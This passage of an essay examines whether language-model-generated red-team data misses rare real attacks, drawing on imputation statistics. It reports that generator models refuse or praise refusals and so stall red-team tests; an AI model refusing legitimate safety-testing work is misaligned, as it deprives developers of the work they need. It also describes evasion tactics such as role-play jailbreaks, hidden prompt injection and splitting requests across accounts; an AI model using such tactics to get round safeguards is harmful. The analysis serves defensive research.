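# Does model-generated red-team data miss the rare end of real attacks?

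## What red-team data is and what it would mean to miss the tail

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find and fix its weaknesses. The term comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy, and was used in computer security before AI developers adopted it. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, red-teaming means writing prompts or whole conversations meant to draw out harmful output, such as abuse, private information or instructions for crimes. These texts are red-team data. Developers use them to test a model before release and to train it.

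Refusal training and guard models both depend heavily on red-team data. In refusal training, developers train the model on good replies to harmful requests, or let it answer such requests and reward the safe answers. A prompt or conversation that still gets the forbidden help is a jailbreak. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the main model, or replies before they reach the user. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) note in *Attack Atlas* that many companies can reach a model only through its maker's interface and so cannot retrain it, which leaves screening as their main option. If the training examples for either defence leave out some kind of attack, the defence has to handle it by generalising from the others.

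### Where the attacks come from

The standard example of attacks by paid people is Anthropic's collection of 38,961 attacks, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Most came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Anthropic asked the workers to make an AI assistant behave badly and suggested some topics, but left the method open. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end of the conversation rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic then trained a scoring model on the workers' choices between replies and used its scores to train assistants to answer less harmfully.

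In-the-wild attacks come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, not for a study or for pay, and are recorded in usage logs. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, pooled six public collections holding 2.2 million conversations. They counted 73,941 failed attempts and 36,288 successful ones, together about 5% of the total. The count is crude because they identified attempts with an automatic toxicity score, which could miss a polite request for dangerous chemistry and flag a rude joke. Two of the six collections also come from events at the DEF CON hacker conference, so the term "in the wild" fits them only loosely.

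A developer can instead ask a language model to write the attacks, starting from a list of harms or from a few "seed" prompts that the model rewords and extends. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a system that supplies data for a detector of hacking misuse. Given a seed objective and a simulated computer environment, the system produces complete records of an AI agent at work, which vary in user persona, underlying model and length. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a model rewrites seed prompts in the character of a security expert or an ordinary user.

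Some developers go further and train a model to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attacker, which is rewarded when it makes a defending model fail. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its task, so the two improve together. Much of the work concerns prompt injection, in which the attack is hidden in a web page or file that an AI agent reads. The developers want a single attacker model to produce varied attacks, but the reward may reduce that variety by favouring attacks that have already succeeded.

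Text from both prompted and trained attackers is generated data, because a language model wrote it, whatever seeds or instructions it received. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets released by December 2024. Of the 102 released since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of model-written text. About half of the 144 were written by hand, but mostly by the researchers who published them. Very few datasets recorded natural use of a chatbot.

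### Why developers generate attacks, and what they doubt about the result

The most obvious reason to generate red-team data with a model is that writing it by hand is slow and expensive. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 specialists in its responsible use. One builder said that a hired cybersecurity expert could spend up to 45 minutes writing a single sample. Others had a few weeks to write thousands of prompts and test models on them. Data protection is another reason. One company must delete real customer feedback after 30 days but doesn't have to delete a synthetic version. A new product also has no past attacks to collect, so its developers have to invent some. *PersonaTeaming* adds that automation spares human red-teamers some exposure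 to disturbing material.

Many of the people Kapania and colleagues interviewed doubted that generated data could closely follow the distribution of real data, and one who ran safety tests had no user data to check it against. They mostly validated data by scrolling through a sample and judging whether it made sense. In one case, every generated reply was about tacos because a single example in the instructions had mentioned Mexican food. Safety training in the generator also caused problems. When a target model refused to produce stereotypes, the model playing the attacker praised the refusal, and the test made no progress. Practitioners often switch to generators without such training for this work. Those who can't will presumably lose prompts on the most serious subjects first, since models refuse those most reliably.

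For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 makers and users of red-team datasets. One described a similar division of labour, based on a working belief rather than a measurement. This practitioner prompts a model with categories of risk to get a broad range of topics, and relies on human-written attacks for nuance and rare cases.

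### Frequent, successful and harmful attacks

"Real attacks" can mean the attacks people send most often, the attacks that work, or the attacks that do the most harm. These groups only partly overlap, so a dataset can represent one well and another badly.

Real attacks are often simple. Rawat and colleagues observe that attacks in practice tend to be less sophisticated than those in academic papers, and Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts in their logs were barely more complex than ordinary conversation on any of a dozen measures. A dataset full of ingenious attacks could therefore represent daily traffic poorly.

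Whether an attack counts as successful depends on the judge. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge rates as successful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 replies, half from each of two models, to eight automatic judges. Success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and the model, while a human annotator's ratings gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The judges differ partly because some count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, while others count only text that could plausibly hurt someone.

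An attack that succeeds in the looser sense can be harmless. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a model that complies with a request for malware but produces code that does nothing. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem".

The tail is the set of attacks that are individually rare in real use, whether or not they are severe. When reviewers labelled 1,000 of the attacks in the Anthropic collection, hate speech was among the most common labels, and the less common ones included both terrorism and animal abuse. These labels describe what paid workers chose to try, not what the public does, but they show how much rare attacks can vary in severity. Rawat and colleagues argue that a defender with a limited budget should put likely attacks first, but that unlikely attacks of high severity still need evaluation. Someone who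 says that a dataset misses the tail may mean that it lacks rare attacks in general or that it lacks the few rare ones that could cause a disaster, and a dataset could have one of these gaps without the other.

### Spread and coverage

Spread is how different the items in a dataset are from each other, and it can be measured from the dataset alone. Coverage is the share of real attacks, by frequency or by kind, that have a close counterpart in the dataset, so measuring it requires something outside the dataset to compare with.

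Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 attacks in a month. Of these, 990 fall into ten familiar kinds, such as scam emails, racist jokes and fake news stories. The other ten are of an eleventh kind, in which someone seeks help with a dangerous pathogen through a long conversation made of innocent-looking steps. A generator writes ten test prompts, one for each familiar kind. The prompts all differ, so the set scores high on spread. It also covers ten of the eleven kinds, which make up 99% of the attacks. But it contains nothing like the one kind of attack that could kill people. Ten rewordings of the pathogen conversation would test that danger better, even though they would have almost no spread and cover only 1% of the attacks. Ten prompts in styles that no real attacker uses would have wide spread but hardly any coverage.

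In practice, people tend to measure spread because it is something they can measure. One practitioner in the study by Kapania and colleagues defined diversity as the number of distinct examples produced by a thousand calls to the generator. Most published work does not measure diversity at all. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported attack success rates and 11 measured the diversity of attacks.

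### How a dataset can miss the tail

The simplest way for a dataset to miss the tail is to contain no examples of a kind of attack. Ganguli and colleagues found no requests for malicious code in the Anthropic collection, although the models used to collect it had trained partly on code. A tactic, meaning a reusable way of framing a harmful request, can also be missing. Anthropic's own staff had broken a model by having it play a malevolent character, but none of the workers' attacks used that tactic. A dataset's format can exclude whole families of attack. Of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked only on single-message attacks, so their data could not include requests spread over many turns.

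A rare kind of attack can also be present in the data but have very little effect on training. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were paid by the task, produced many attacks quickly by swapping words in a single sentence pattern. One practitioner found that, for more than 100 harmful actions in BeaverTails, a widely used set of harmful questions, most entries were rewordings of the same action. Such repetition leaves the unusual examples in place but shrinks their share, so training that samples the data evenly will seldom select them.

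Sometimes a red-team dataset covers the right topics but words its prompts unlike real attacks. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that public safety datasets overuse "triggering cues", wording that tends to set off a refusal by itself, and that this overuse also fills them with near-duplicates. Someone with a real harmful purpose has good reason to avoid such wording. Rawat and colleagues describe a dataset of prompt injections in which many items open with the same phrase. A guard model trained on it may learn to detect the phrase instead of the attack, and a test built from the same items would not reveal the mistake.

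Filters remove attacks after someone has written or collected them. One practitioner in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out adversarial prompts from chat logs, then kept only those whose replies a second classifier labeled harmful. The moderation tool has no category for misinformation, as Wan and colleagues point out, so filtering with it is likely to discard many misinformation attacks. Keeping only successful attacks creates another gap, because a guard model should block attempts whether or not they would have worked, as Rawat and colleagues stress. An attack that fails against one model may also succeed against another.

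### Human attackers cluster too

These faults also occur in human red-teaming. In the Anthropic collection, about 50 of the 324 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so most of the data reflects a small group's habits. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) explains why human attacks cluster. People given open-ended tasks, which are meant to encourage exploration, drift towards weaknesses they already know or can easily exploit. Paying them for easily identified harms strengthens this tendency, and people with similar backgrounds tend to think of similar attacks. Hiring more attackers costs money and may only add more attacks of the same kind.

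Weidinger and colleagues addressed this by assigning targets. Each of 225 red-teamers received instructions that randomly set which rule to make the model break, how aggressively to push, what kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target. The red-teamers chose the topic themselves. The researchers grouped samples from the resulting 8,360 dialogues into 20 clusters by subject, together with samples from the Anthropic collection, a DEF CON event and real conversations that users had flagged for undesired behaviour. The assigned dialogues were mainly about gender and race, as the instructions intended, while those from the open-ended projects were concentrated on other subjects without anyone planning it. All the red-team collections differed from real use. One cluster, about software and image analysis, held 426 of the 3,165 flagged conversations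 but only 12 of the 11,626 red-team dialogues. That gap overstates how many real attacks the red-team data missed, because many of the flagged conversations were presumably ordinary requests that went wrong.

Assigned parameters spread attackers evenly over a list that somebody has to write. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and concluded that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". They also ran 22,500 attacks with the same attacking model, changing only the instructions. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the target harm produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. The experiment measured success rather than variety, so it bears on coverage only indirectly. Still, the result makes it hard to blame or credit a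 generator for a dataset without looking at the instructions it was given.

### Narrower than what?

In-the-wild attacks are the natural standard for judging generated data, but logs of them are only a partial sample. One of the collections that Creo and colleagues used came from a site that encouraged people to share their wildest conversations, and an attacker with serious intentions would be unlikely to post there. Attacks also change, and a practitioner who ran jailbreaking contests told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that no dataset is ever representative because "it's kind of a moving target". Human-written data needs to be compared with in-the-wild attacks too, since developers would often use it instead of generated data.

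The answer can depend on the measure used. Distances between texts show how spread out the data is, counts of tactics show the variety of methods, and only a comparison with real attacks shows how well the data covers them. The overall score on any of these measures can be high even when the rare and severe kinds of attack are missing.

A gap in the data also matters less if the defence generalises to the missing attacks. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) studies this generalisation for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, but refusal training and guard models may behave differently. The question is whether generated data omits kinds of real attack, especially rare ones, that human-written data would have included, and whether defences built on generated data fail more often against those attacks.

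## What the statistics of missing data predicts

A developer who has records of some real attacks and wants examples of the rest has a missing-data problem, like a survey researcher whose respondents skip questions or a medical statistician whose patients drop out of a trial. Imputation means filling in missing values with predictions from the observed ones. Here, the recorded attacks are the observed data, the unrecorded attacks are the missing data, and the language model that writes new attacks is the imputer. The comparison is useful because statisticians know exactly how some kinds of imputation lose the tail, and how to prevent it.

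The comparison is imperfect. Survey analysts usually know something about each gap, such as a person's age and occupation when only the income is missing. Nobody has partial records of unseen attacks or knows how many there are. In place of the known answers, a generator has to work from whatever the developer supplies, such as a category of harm, a seed prompt or a description of an attacker. Attacks are also texts, so a formula about variance applies only to some numerical measure of them, such as their length, their number of turns or how openly they state the harmful aim.

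### Three ways for data to go missing

How much an imputer can recover depends on why the data is missing. In *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of the textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* (2018), the statistician Stef van Buuren uses a weighing scale to explain a classification that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. If the scale's batteries run out, every weight has the same chance of being missing, and the data is missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the analyst knows which surface each object stood on, the data is missing at random, which means that the chance of a gap depends only on things the analyst observed. If the scale fails more often for heavy objects, the data is missing not at random, because the chance that a weight is missing depends on the weight itself.

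Attacks can be missing in all three ways. If a developer stores a random one in every hundred conversations, the others are missing completely at random. If it stores more conversations from free accounts than from paid ones and records the account type, attacks are missing at random, provided that nothing else affects storage. If it stores only the attacks that an automatic filter flags, attacks worded to get past the filter are missing not at random, because their wording kept them out, and the stored attacks contain no sign of them.

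### How averages lose the tail

The mildest case, data missing completely at random, is enough to show how imputation can narrow a dataset. Suppose an analyst fills each gap with a single best guess and measures error by its square, as is usual. Let Y be the missing value and X the things the analyst knows about the case. For a guess c, the expected squared error is

Var(Y | X) + (c − E[Y | X])².

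The guess affects only the second term, which is zero when c equals E[Y | X], the average of Y among cases with the same X. So the most accurate filler is always an average, and averages vary less than the things they average. The law of total variance gives the exact amount:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The share of Var(Y) that comes from the first term on the right is R², the proportion of variance that the predictors explain. If Y has variance σ², the filled-in values therefore have variance R²σ². Now let a fraction m of the values be missing completely at random. The observed values keep variance σ², the filled-in ones have variance R²σ², and both groups have the same mean, so the variance of the whole completed set is

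(1 − m)σ² + mR²σ² = (1 − m + mR²)σ².

*Masking criteria for selecting an imputation model* (2025) gives a simple example of the same failure. If an analyst fills in missing values of Y with conditional averages, the estimated mean of Y is right but the estimated mean of Y² is biased.

*Predicting missing values. A good idea?* (van Buuren, 2026) tests the effect on simulated samples of 1,000, with half of the outcome values deleted and then filled in by regression. The standard deviation fell from 1.15 to 1.11 when the predictors explained 85% of the variance, and from 1.04 to 0.82 when they explained 26%. The formula gives drops to 1.11 and 0.83.

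The tail shrinks much more than the variance. If a feature of attacks follows a standard normal distribution, 80% of the attacks are missing, and the predictors explain half the variance, then the variance of the completed set is 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, a loss of 40%. But the filled-in values have a standard deviation of only about 0.71, so a value three units from the mean is more than four of their standard deviations out.

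| Distance from the mean | Share of the true data | Share of the completed data | Completed share as a fraction of the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 standard deviation | 31.7% | 18.9% | 60% |
| More than 2 | 4.55% | 1.28% | 28% |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 0.056% | 21% |
| More than 4 | 0.0063% | 0.0013% | 20% |

In a million attacks, about 2,700 would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. The 200,000 observed attacks contain about 540 of these. The other 800,000 should contain 2,160, but the filled-in versions contain 18. Far enough out, almost all the extreme cases in the completed set are ones that someone observed, so the last column levels off at 20%. Better predictors reduce this loss. If they explained 90% of the variance, the completed set would keep 92% of the variance but still lose a third of the cases beyond three standard deviations.

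Van Buuren's simulation shows the same pattern at a less extreme cut-off. With weak predictors, the share of cases above the original 90th percentile fell from 10% to 5.4%. It fell to 3.9% when van Buuren deleted more outcomes among cases that scored high on one of the predictors. Those outcomes were still missing at random, but more of them were high. missForest, a common tool that predicts missing values with many decision trees, did about as badly in the same two tests, at 5.7% and 4.7%. But not every tool that minimises error narrows the data. With the same weak predictors, softImpute at its default settings put 17.7% of cases above the cut-off, because its filled-in values were far too spread out.

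Checking the filled-in values against the true ones would not reveal the problem. In another simulation, in *2.6 Imputation is not prediction*, van Buuren compared plain predictions with predictions plus random noise. The plain predictions had a typical error of 0.725 and the noisy ones 1.025, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the method that distorts the data. Practitioners who validate generated prompts by reading a sample can miss a similar problem, because every prompt can be a good example of an attack while the set has too few strange ones.

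### Putting the variation back

The simplest remedy, called stochastic regression imputation, is to add noise. The analyst draws a random residual with variance (1 − R²)σ², the part the predictors leave unexplained, and adds it to each predicted value. The filled-in values then have variance R²σ² + (1 − R²)σ² = σ², the correct value. In van Buuren's simulation, this method brought the standard deviation back to 1.04 and the share above the cut-off to 10.1% for both patterns of deletion.

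Adding noise with the correct variance restores the tail only if the noise also has the right shape. In the earlier example, with 80% missing and R² = 0.5, suppose the true residuals follow a bell curve but the analyst adds noise of the correct variance that is spread evenly between two limits. The completed set has a variance of exactly 1, but only about 0.14% of it lies beyond three standard deviations, roughly half the true 0.27%, because the added noise never exceeds its limits. A generator could likewise pass a check on overall spread and still produce too few extreme attacks.

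In *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*, van Buuren fills gaps in New York air quality data by predicting ozone from sunshine and adding noise. The noise has the same spread everywhere, but real ozone readings vary more on sunny days. So the completed data covers high ozone levels poorly, and one filled-in value is negative, which is impossible for ozone.

Predictive mean matching fills gaps in a dataset with real values from other cases, which avoids impossible values. In *3.4 Predictive mean matching*, van Buuren describes how the analyst first predicts a value for every case, including the complete ones. For each gap, the analyst finds a few complete cases, typically three to ten, whose predictions are closest to the prediction for the gap. The analyst then picks one of these "donors" at random and uses its real value. Because the values come from actual cases, they are realistic even when the prediction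 model is somewhat wrong. The closest equivalent in red-teaming would be to fill out a dataset by repeating real attacks from similar situations.

Predictive mean matching cannot produce anything more extreme than the data it started with. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks are on record. The full set would contain two or three attacks beyond three standard deviations, but there is a 58% chance that the 200 contain none, in which case matching cannot create one. If the record does contain one, matching may copy it many times, and van Buuren calls this duplication the method's obvious danger when much of the data is missing. *Towards an MI-proper Predictive Mean Matching* notes that the method depends on having near donors and makes no sense for truncated data, where everything past some limit is absent. One variant adds only the donor's residual to the new prediction, which allows values outside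 the observed range.

### Shrunken data and shrunken error bars

People use "variance deflation" for two problems. The first is too little spread in the completed data, because the filled-in values are too close together. The second is a standard error (the measure of how uncertain an estimate is) that comes out too small, because the analysis treats filled-in values as observed. Stochastic regression, which adds noise to the filled-in values, fixes the spread, but Van Buuren's overview in *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions* still lists its standard errors as too small.

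Suppose a developer has 200 real attacks, generates 800 more that imitate them, and finds that a guard model misses 10% of the combined 1,000. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. But if the generator knew nothing about attacks beyond those 200, the extra 800 added no information about the real world, and the margin should be at least 4.2 points, the same as for 200 attacks. The developer would be overconfident even if the generated attacks had the right spread. If their spread is too small, the 10% estimate may also be wrong, and the narrow margin will make it look more reliable than it is.

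Rubin's method of multiple imputation deals with the standard error. The analyst fills in the gaps M times with different random draws, producing M completed datasets, and runs the same analysis on each. The average of the M answers is the final estimate. Its variance, which statisticians write T, is

T = W + (1 + 1/M)B,

where W is the average of the variances that the M analyses report, and B is the variance of the M answers around their average. W reflects ordinary sampling error. B reflects uncertainty about the missing values, since the answers would all agree if the gaps hardly mattered. The extra B/M allows for using a limited number of datasets. In an example from *2.3 Why and when multiple imputation works*, van Buuren estimates how body-mass index changes with age from ten completed datasets. W is 0.906 and B is 0.238, so T is 0.906 + 1.1 × 0.238, or 1.17. The standard error rises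 from 0.95 to 1.08. Analysts traditionally made three to five datasets, but *2.8 How many imputations?* reports that 20 to 100 often work better.

For B to be accurate, the differences among the M datasets must reflect uncertainty in the prediction model's coefficients as well as random noise, because the analyst estimated those coefficients from limited data. A sound procedure, which Rubin called proper, draws a new set of plausible coefficients for each dataset before drawing the values. Using one fixed model and changing only the noise makes B too small.

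### Language models make draws

In principle, a language model could reproduce the range of real attacks, and then none of this would matter much. A language model writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how the pick uses those probabilities, and temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. Basic training on text rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that actually came next. On average, the model does best by matching the true frequencies of all the tokens, including the rare ones, whereas a model trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting an average.

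A language model at temperature 1 resembles stochastic imputation. If 1% of real attacks used some tactic and the model had learned the distribution of real attacks perfectly, 1% of its samples would use that tactic. The formula (1 − m + mR²)σ² therefore does not apply, and it does not prove that generated attacks must be too narrow. A prediction of narrowness has to come from something else in how people train and use generators.

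Lowering the sampling temperature below 1 makes likely choices likelier, because the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A normal distribution has a density proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²). Raising that to the power 1/τ gives exp(−x²/2τσ²), which is a normal density with variance τσ². At a temperature of 0.7, the variance is 70% of the original, but the share beyond three of the original standard deviations drops from 0.27% to about 0.034%, an eighth of what it was.

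The same calculation works for kinds of attack. In the earlier example, a chatbot receives ten familiar kinds of attack in equal numbers and, in 1% of cases, a long innocent-looking conversation about a pathogen. If a generator chose among the eleven kinds at a temperature of 0.7, it would choose the pathogen conversation 0.38% of the time, or about four times in a thousand attacks instead of ten. In practice the sampler applies the temperature to each token, not to the choice of attack, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Many samplers also discard the least likely tokens, which can make some texts impossible to generate.

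Quality filters can narrow the data in a similar way. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the familiar attacks but only 20% of the pathogen conversations, because those look off-topic or harmless. The share of pathogen conversations would fall from 1% to 0.25%, or to 0.09%, about one in a thousand, when combined with the lower temperature. Each step looks reasonable, and neither replaces a value with an average. Further training with a reward can act like a lower temperature even when the sampling temperature is 1, because it shifts probability towards high-reward outputs.

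A generator can also have the wrong distribution from the start. It learned mostly from public text, where people discuss jailbreaks, and not from a representative log of people attempting them. When a developer asks it for an attack, its samples reflect what it learned about texts that answer such a request. Another million samples would measure that distribution more precisely but bring it no closer to real attacks. This parallels Rubin's warning about fixed coefficients, since the variation among one model's samples doesn't show how much a different, equally reasonable model's samples would differ. Using several generators would show some of that difference but probably still understate it, because the major language models learned from much of the same text.

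### Two uses of the comparison for language models

Researchers have begun to apply ideas from imputation to language models. In *The Synthetic Imputation Approach*, Timoneda (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write additional political texts for rare categories, so that a researcher with too few real examples of one category could train a classifier, a smaller model that sorts texts into categories. For each new text, Timoneda drew five real examples at random and asked GPT-4o for a text with the same general character but different content, names and countries.

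In one test, Timoneda took 151 nostalgic sentences from party manifestos, kept 50, 75 or 100 of them, and generated enough new ones to bring the total back to 151. The classifier was judged by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of nostalgic sentences it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. It scored 0.822 with all 151 real sentences. With 75 real sentences, it scored 0.829 when generated ones were added and 0.655 without them. With 50, it scored 0.851 and 0.471. A second test, on speeches to foreign audiences, had similar results. The classifier scored 0.895 with all 218 real speeches, 0.902 with 75 real speeches plus generated ones, and 0.923 with 50 plus generated ones.

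Replacing real data with generated data raised the score, which Timoneda treats as a warning. The classifier's test examples included generated texts. If these are too similar to each other, they are easy to recognise, which inflates the score. An older method that rewrites existing sentences word by word scored 0.982 with 50 real sentences, which is even more suspicious. Timoneda therefore counts a score close to that of the all-real data as success, and recommends at least 75 real examples.

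These results are encouraging for anyone who needs a workable classifier, but they provide little evidence about rare attacks. A category's average score hardly changes if the classifier fails on the few strangest examples. A match at 75 could also result from two errors that cancel out, if the generated texts make the test easier but their narrow range makes the classifier worse. And Timoneda removed real texts at random, so the remaining texts were representative of the removed ones. A developer can't assume that the attacks they have collected are representative of the ones they are missing.

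The instructions may also make the texts more typical. GPT-4o had to preserve what the five examples had in common. If one of the 75 nostalgic sentences was unusual, it would appear in only about one request in fifteen, usually with four ordinary sentences that would determine what the group had in common. This is quite close to averaging, even though the model is drawing samples. A developer who gives a generator a few mixed seed attacks and asks for more "like these" could have the same problem. Giving the generator one unusual seed at a time would avoid it.

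Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tests whether a language model becomes suitably unsure when information is missing. The data were 400 passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Van Buuren gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a question with all, part or none of the passage that answered it, and sampled ten answers at temperature 0.7. A good imputer should give more varied answers as more of the passage is removed.

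The model's ten answers to each question scattered more by one measure, entropy, which rose steadily as van Buuren cut the passage. Entropy was about 80% lower with the full passage than without it. But the share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one stayed high. Among the 148 questions where the passage made the most difference, accuracy fell to 5%, while about half of the answers to a typical question still agreed. For 41 of the 400 questions, the model answered correctly with the passage and gave essentially the same wrong answer every time without it. For example, one question asked what AFC stands for in a passage about American football, and without the passage the model kept naming Asia's football confederation.

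Those 41 cases matter most for red-teaming because repeated sampling gave no sign that another answer existed, and a generator that always produces the same few tactics for some harm would give no sign of others either. The number can't be assumed to hold for attacks, because the experiment used one small model and answers of one to three words, and the temperature of 0.7 will have removed some variety. Van Buuren suggests that the softmax, the formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, is partly at fault. That seems doubtful, since the formula can produce a flat distribution as easily as a peaked one, and training determines the scores it receives.

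### When the missing attacks are different

Every remedy described so far assumes that recorded attacks can represent the missing ones after adjusting for what is known about them. But someone planning serious harm may avoid services that keep logs, run an open model privately, or split a request across accounts so that no single conversation looks like an attack. Attackers have more reason to hide when their purpose is more dangerous, so these attacks are missing not at random and the assumption fails.

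In *3.8 Nonignorable missing data*, van Buuren writes the problem as an equation. Let R = 1 mean that a case is on record and R = 0 that it is missing. Then

P(Y) = P(Y | R = 1)P(R = 1) + P(Y | R = 0)P(R = 0).

The records contain information about P(Y | R = 1), the distribution of Y among observed cases, but not about P(Y | R = 0), its distribution among missing cases. Imputing the missing cases therefore requires an assumption, usually that they resemble observed cases with the same known characteristics. Any other assumption about the missing cases would fit the records just as well.

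Suppose a log contains 990 familiar attacks and 10 pathogen conversations. If the log includes half of all attacks of every kind, pathogen conversations really are 1% of the total. But if it includes half of the familiar attacks and only one in twenty pathogen conversations, there were 1,980 familiar attacks and 200 pathogen conversations, so pathogen conversations are about 9% of the total. An imputation method that uses only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Adding more noise, using more donors or creating a hundred completed datasets would not change this, because all of these start from the same 1,000 records. Rubin's B would not reveal the error either, because all the completed datasets would share the false assumption.

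The damage can be hard to see in summary figures such as the average. Van Buuren gives a hypothetical example in which the chance that a patient's blood pressure is missing rises from zero at the highest readings to 35% at the lowest. The observed readings average 151.6, close to the true average of 150, even though the missing readings average 138.6. But the lowest reading's share of the observed data is about a quarter smaller than its share of the complete data.

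Generators that refuse to write dangerous attacks also leave a gap, but one that is easier to see. A developer can count the refusals in each category of request, then retry, switch to a model that refuses less, or give more weight to the prompts the generator did write. This works if refusals depend only on the category. It fails if, within a category, the generator writes the mild attacks but refuses the most severe ones or silently tones them down, because giving mild prompts more weight does not supply the missing severe ones.

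Van Buuren concludes that there is "no purely statistical solution" when data is missing not at random. Information has to come from outside the dataset. For attacks, the sources could include police investigations, incident reports, other companies' logs or experts who know how people have carried out similar crimes without AI. Unlike an ordinary regression, a language model also brings some outside knowledge. Its training text covers fraud, espionage and past attacks on computers, so it can write an attack that appears in no log. This is an advantage over the textbook methods, but we can't confirm from the log that real attackers do anything similar. Human red-teamers are in the same position, because they also use what they happen to know to fill in attacks they have not seen.

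Statisticians use sensitivity analysis when outside evidence is thin. They change the assumption about the missing cases by stated amounts and check whether the conclusion still holds. For blood pressure, van Buuren suggests lowering the filled-in values by 5 or 10 units, and considers 20 implausibly large. A developer could do something similar with the pathogen conversations. Suppose a guard model misses 1% of familiar attacks and half of the pathogen conversations. If both kinds are equally likely to be logged, the guard misses 1.5% of all attacks. If pathogen conversations are ten times less likely to be logged, it misses 5.5%. Van Buuren advises doing this only with a firm idea of which scenarios are reasonable, since anyone can get an alarming result from a far-fetched one. The method also needs at least a few examples to reweight, so it can't account for a kind of attack that has never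 reached any log and that nobody has thought to write.

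## Generated survey answers and user messages compared with real ones

Surveys and public chat logs allow a direct test of whether generated text is too narrow, because a researcher can compare a generated answer with the one a real person gave in the same situation. The people in them are not attacking anything, but this comparison is rarely possible with attacks.

### Survey answers

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, compared language models' answers with real ones from a spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey about AI at work, which covered all 27 European Union countries. They averaged answers on four-point scales into three scores: general attitudes to AI (10,935 people), its effects on work (12,583), and specific uses at work such as monitoring staff or firing them automatically (also 12,583). They gave the models a profile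 of each person, including country, age, education, job and political interest, and had them answer the questions as that person. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, all at a temperature of 0.5. For comparison, they also fitted four ordinary statistical methods to some respondents' real answers and used them to predict the other respondents' answers.

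The table gives the standard deviation of each set of answers as a fraction of that of the real answers, so 1 means the spread matches and anything lower means it is too narrow.

| Source of answers | General attitudes | Effects on work | Uses at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | 0.48–0.53 | 0.45–0.48 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Claude | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| GPT | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
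| Grok | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The ordinary predictions fit the variance formula for conditional averages, which implies that the ratio of their standard deviation to that of the real answers should roughly equal their correlation with the real answers. For the best method, a random forest, the correlations were 0.52, 0.50 and 0.54, and the ratios were 0.48, 0.45 and 0.55.

Eleven of the language models' twelve results have too narrow a spread, though most are wider than the ordinary predictions. The exception is Grok's general attitudes, whose spread is a third too wide. Grok's answers on effects have almost the right spread. Both sets still match the real answers poorly, because Grok's average was too negative by 0.18 points on general attitudes and 0.42 on effects.

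A shifted average can remove more of the tail than a narrow spread. On uses at work, all four models' average scores were too negative, by 0.26 to 0.69 points, and GPT's was off by 0.27. If the scores follow bell curves, about 17% of real respondents score above 3 (clearly in favour), but only about 5% of GPT's do. With the right average and the same narrow spread, 12% of GPT's would score above 3. The study's percentile comparisons stop at the 10th and 90th, so they give no direct evidence about answers as rare as one in a thousand.

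### Accurate answers with the wrong distribution

The random forest predicted individuals best, with a mean squared error of 0.246 on general attitudes. Claude's was 0.292, Gemini's 0.335, GPT's 0.364 and Grok's 0.627. But van Buuren's simulation with added noise showed that a less accurate sample can have a better distribution.

A perfect imputer would draw each answer at random from those that people with the same profile really give. Its expected squared error, with Y as the real answer, Ỹ as the drawn one and X as the profile, would be

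E[(Y − Ỹ)²] = 2E[Var(Y | X)],

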